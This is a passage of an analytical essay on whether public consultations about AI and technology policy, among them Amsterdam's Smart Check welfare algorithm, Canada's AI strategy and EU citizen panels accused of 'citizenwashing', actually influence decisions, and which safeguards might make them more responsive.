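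A firm that consults the public on its own project can easily steer the process to serve its own interests. Even so, consultation did not win Sidewalk Labs public consent. In 2019 it asked for influence over a much larger area, and campaigners organised against it. Waterfront Toronto held the company to the original 12 acres and made it drop its plan for a new body to govern the district's data. Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020, blaming the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. Opposition could still change the terms because the agency had kept the final decision, though much of that opposition came from outside the company's meetings.

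Amsterdam spent years developing an algorithm called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city's Participation Council, which advises on behalf of people on benefits, objected, but the city still tested the system on real applications in 2023. Developers had worked to remove a bias against people without Dutch nationality, but in the trial the system wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

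Amsterdam had decided to build and test the algorithm before the council's objections could stop it, but had not committed to using it regardless of the results. The council's worries proved justified, but the city abandoned the algorithm because of its own test results, which makes this a case of non-adoption. Claimants could reasonably conclude that officials respond to data and not to them, but also that officials will drop a system that doesn't work, which is a decent reason for some trust.

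Canada's government gave the public 30 days in October 2025 to comment on a new national AI strategy, while a task force of experts worked to a similar timetable. More than 11,000 people and organisations responded. Civil society groups called the process rushed and set up their own consultation. The minister for AI had already said in June that the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits. This is evidence that the government had settled its direction before consulting the public. Proving that it had also settled the strategy, and that the consultation was cover, would require drafts from before October that closely match the final text. The short deadline left people who don't follow AI policy for a living little time to find out about the consultation and write a useful reply.

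### Comments on AI in three countries

Thirty days is not unusually short. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three governments that invited written comments on AI and published them.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | National AI roadmap | AI models that anyone can download |
| Comment period | About nine weeks, 2023 | Nine days, 2024 | About five weeks, 2024 |
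| Comments | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Largest group of respondents | Individuals (36% of published comments) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (74%) |
| What followed | Report linking comments to measures | Final roadmap six days later | Report that did not explain the comments' influence |

Colombia's timetable is the most suspicious. The ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the invitation, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content, with no indication of any changes that came from the public. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and used them to refine the text. Six days was long enough to read all 73 replies but left little time to rethink the draft.

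The American consultation had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Six days before the comment period closed, the official in charge said the agency had "listened to concerns", without saying what they were. Many of the anonymous respondents strongly favoured openly available models, and the agency's report advised against restricting them for the time being. This agreement doesn't show that the comments had any influence, because the agency may already have held that view.

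Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, which also held a virtual town hall and eleven roundtables. Its interim report described what people had said and linked their concerns to actions, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards. The researchers argue that governments which don't listen are unlikely to build trust in AI, but their study looked at documents and didn't measure trust. They cite an OECD finding that only 32% of people across its member countries think a government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. Most people therefore don't expect to influence the decision, and a sponsor who ignores them may have less trust to lose than one who has raised their hopes, as Macron did.

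### Who briefed the EU's citizens

Organisers have more opportunity to steer a mini-public, where they choose the speakers and the reading, than a written consultation, where people choose their own arguments. For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) sat in on every session of the European Commission's 2023 panel of 150 people on virtual worlds (such as the "metaverse" that Meta was then promoting) and Belgium's 2024 panel on AI.

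Petit and Oleart accuse both of "citizenwashing", creating the illusion that the public has taken part in a decision with no intention of seriously considering its input. They first point out that the Commission asked what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", which left no room to ask whether public money should support them at all. The Commission had been holding workshops with industry since 2021. Three months after the panel ended, it published a strategy that, according to Petit and Oleart, mentioned the citizens mostly where their recommendations supported the Commission's own arguments.

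They also criticise the evidence the members heard. At the virtual worlds panel, a Renault director spoke as an expert, and the organisers played a three-minute promotional film about Renault's use of the technology without offering a critical view. On one day, experts' answers to members' questions alternated with an improvised comedy act. Only one of the 23 final recommendations mentioned binding legislation.

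In Belgium, the organisers gave members no briefing at the start, but they did hand out a list of books and films that included a book by Microsoft's president. More than 40 experts contributed, but none were critics from trade unions or digital rights groups. The most serious charge is that the organisers changed the line-up of experts for the final session to "re-balance" members' view, because they thought members had become too critical of AI.

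That is direct evidence that organisers tried to steer the panel, but it doesn't show how far they succeeded. The panel's final messages stressed European competitiveness and private investment, as EU policy does, but many Europeans might say the same without any prompting. To test whether the steering changed the messages, organisers would have to run two panels drawn from the same pool, give them different speakers and compare the results. Petit and Oleart are also open critics of the technology industry, and in Belgium they could follow only the French-speaking groups. Their evidence shows that organisers favoured certain views, but not that technology companies told them to.

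The Belgian panel first met two months after EU institutions had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so its members could not have influenced the Act. But the panel's stated purpose was to inspire the EU's priorities for 2024 to 2029, and those were still open, at least formally, until leaders adopted them in June 2024.

Members of a captured panel may enjoy it and leave with more trust in the sponsor, because they can't see which experts the organisers left out. High ratings from participants, like those at Meta's company-sponsored forums, therefore don't rule out capture. To detect it, someone has to check the list of speakers and who chose them.

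### The charge of participation-washing

Sloane, Moss and two colleagues warned of "participation-washing" in AI, an idea similar to "citizenwashing", in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, first published in 2020. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Much of machine learning already relies on participation as work, from people who label images for low pay to web users who unknowingly produce training data. Consultation usually means short projects in which designers ask for people's views and then leave. Participation as justice would involve lasting relationships in which the people affected hold real power.

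Participation-washing, in their sense, happens when a company uses the good name of the last of these while practising one of the others. The problem is wider than using participation as cover, because a company could follow every suggestion it receives and still exploit the people who made them by keeping all the profit and giving them nothing. The paper argues from examples and doesn't estimate how common the practice is. It does suggest asking who benefits from the advice, which adoption rates don't measure.

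Sponsors have good replies to such charges. Advisory bodies are not meant to bind elected governments, which answer to voters, and most people prefer mini-publics to be only advisory. A government may also have to consider budgets, courts or treaties that the panel did not. And adopting only part of a proposal can improve it, as the experts thought happened with France's broader environmental label.

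This defence works only if the sponsor was honest about its intentions and explains its choices. Macron would have had a much easier time if he had promised to consider each proposal and give reasons. Facebook did state its terms in advance, but an advisory vote is hard to defend as consultation when the company has overridden every result it disliked.

Sponsors can also point to exercises that changed policy. South Korea's president accepted a verdict on two reactors that went against the government's plans. Averchenkova and colleagues found that several of the French convention's proposals had not been part of political debate before it met, which suggests that its members put new ideas on the agenda. No one can know whether those ideas would have emerged anyway, but their novelty is better evidence of influence than a count of measures the government already favoured.

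### Do safeguards help?

The OECD recommends that a sponsor publicly commit to respond to participants' recommendations or act on them, have an arm's-length team run the exercise, and report regularly on what it has done. These are sensible rules, but the OECD's collection of cases can't show that they work. Every sponsor in it had already agreed to respond or act, so there are no cases without that commitment for comparison.

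The Spanish study partly tests the effect of outside organisers. It gave each exercise one point each for having facilitators, providing good information and hiring external consultants. Councils fully carried out an estimated 45% of proposals from exercises with all three, compared with 24% from those with none. However, the score doesn't separate the consultants from the other two features, and a council that spent money on a good process was probably more willing to listen from the start. Involving another public authority, which might have held the council to account, made no significant difference.

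Hiring an outside firm doesn't guarantee independence either. The same French consultancy, Missions Publiques, helped organise the climate convention and both panels that Petit and Oleart criticise. They report that it had lobbied the Commission to hold a panel on technology. A firm that hopes for the next contract has a reason not to embarrass the client. It would be safer to let a separate body, with members from opposing sides, approve the question and the speakers. South Korea's reactor debate did something similar with its briefing book, in which each side wrote a chapter.

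The best evidence for a prior commitment comes from participatory budgeting, where the council has often set aside the money before anyone votes. Spanish councils fully carried out an estimated 51% of proposals from participatory budgeting and 30% of those from other exercises, after allowing for cost. But the commitment may not explain the whole gap, because participatory budgeting also differs in that residents usually ask for specific things a council can build. A grand promise without a procedure behind it can do harm, as it did in France. Courant thinks the French government might have prevented the trouble by committing at the outset to put the whole report to a referendum. That would have made it harder for the government to accept some proposals and drop others, though voters can still reject proposals, as Irish voters have done with some that began in assemblies.

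Public follow-up has the least evidence behind it. France held a session for members to judge the government's response, the Commission invited its panel to an online feedback event ten months later, and Australia published its interim report. No study of these exercises measured trust before and after people heard what had happened to their advice. Follow-up makes it easier to see when a sponsor has broken its word, as the French ratings show, so it could lower trust where trust is undeserved.

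A written consultation would be an easy place to test whether reporting back to people raises their trust. The government could send a random half of the respondents a short account of what it did with their suggestions and why, then survey everyone a month later. If all of Canada's roughly 11,000 respondents had answered such a survey, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in trust as small as about a twentieth of a standard deviation.
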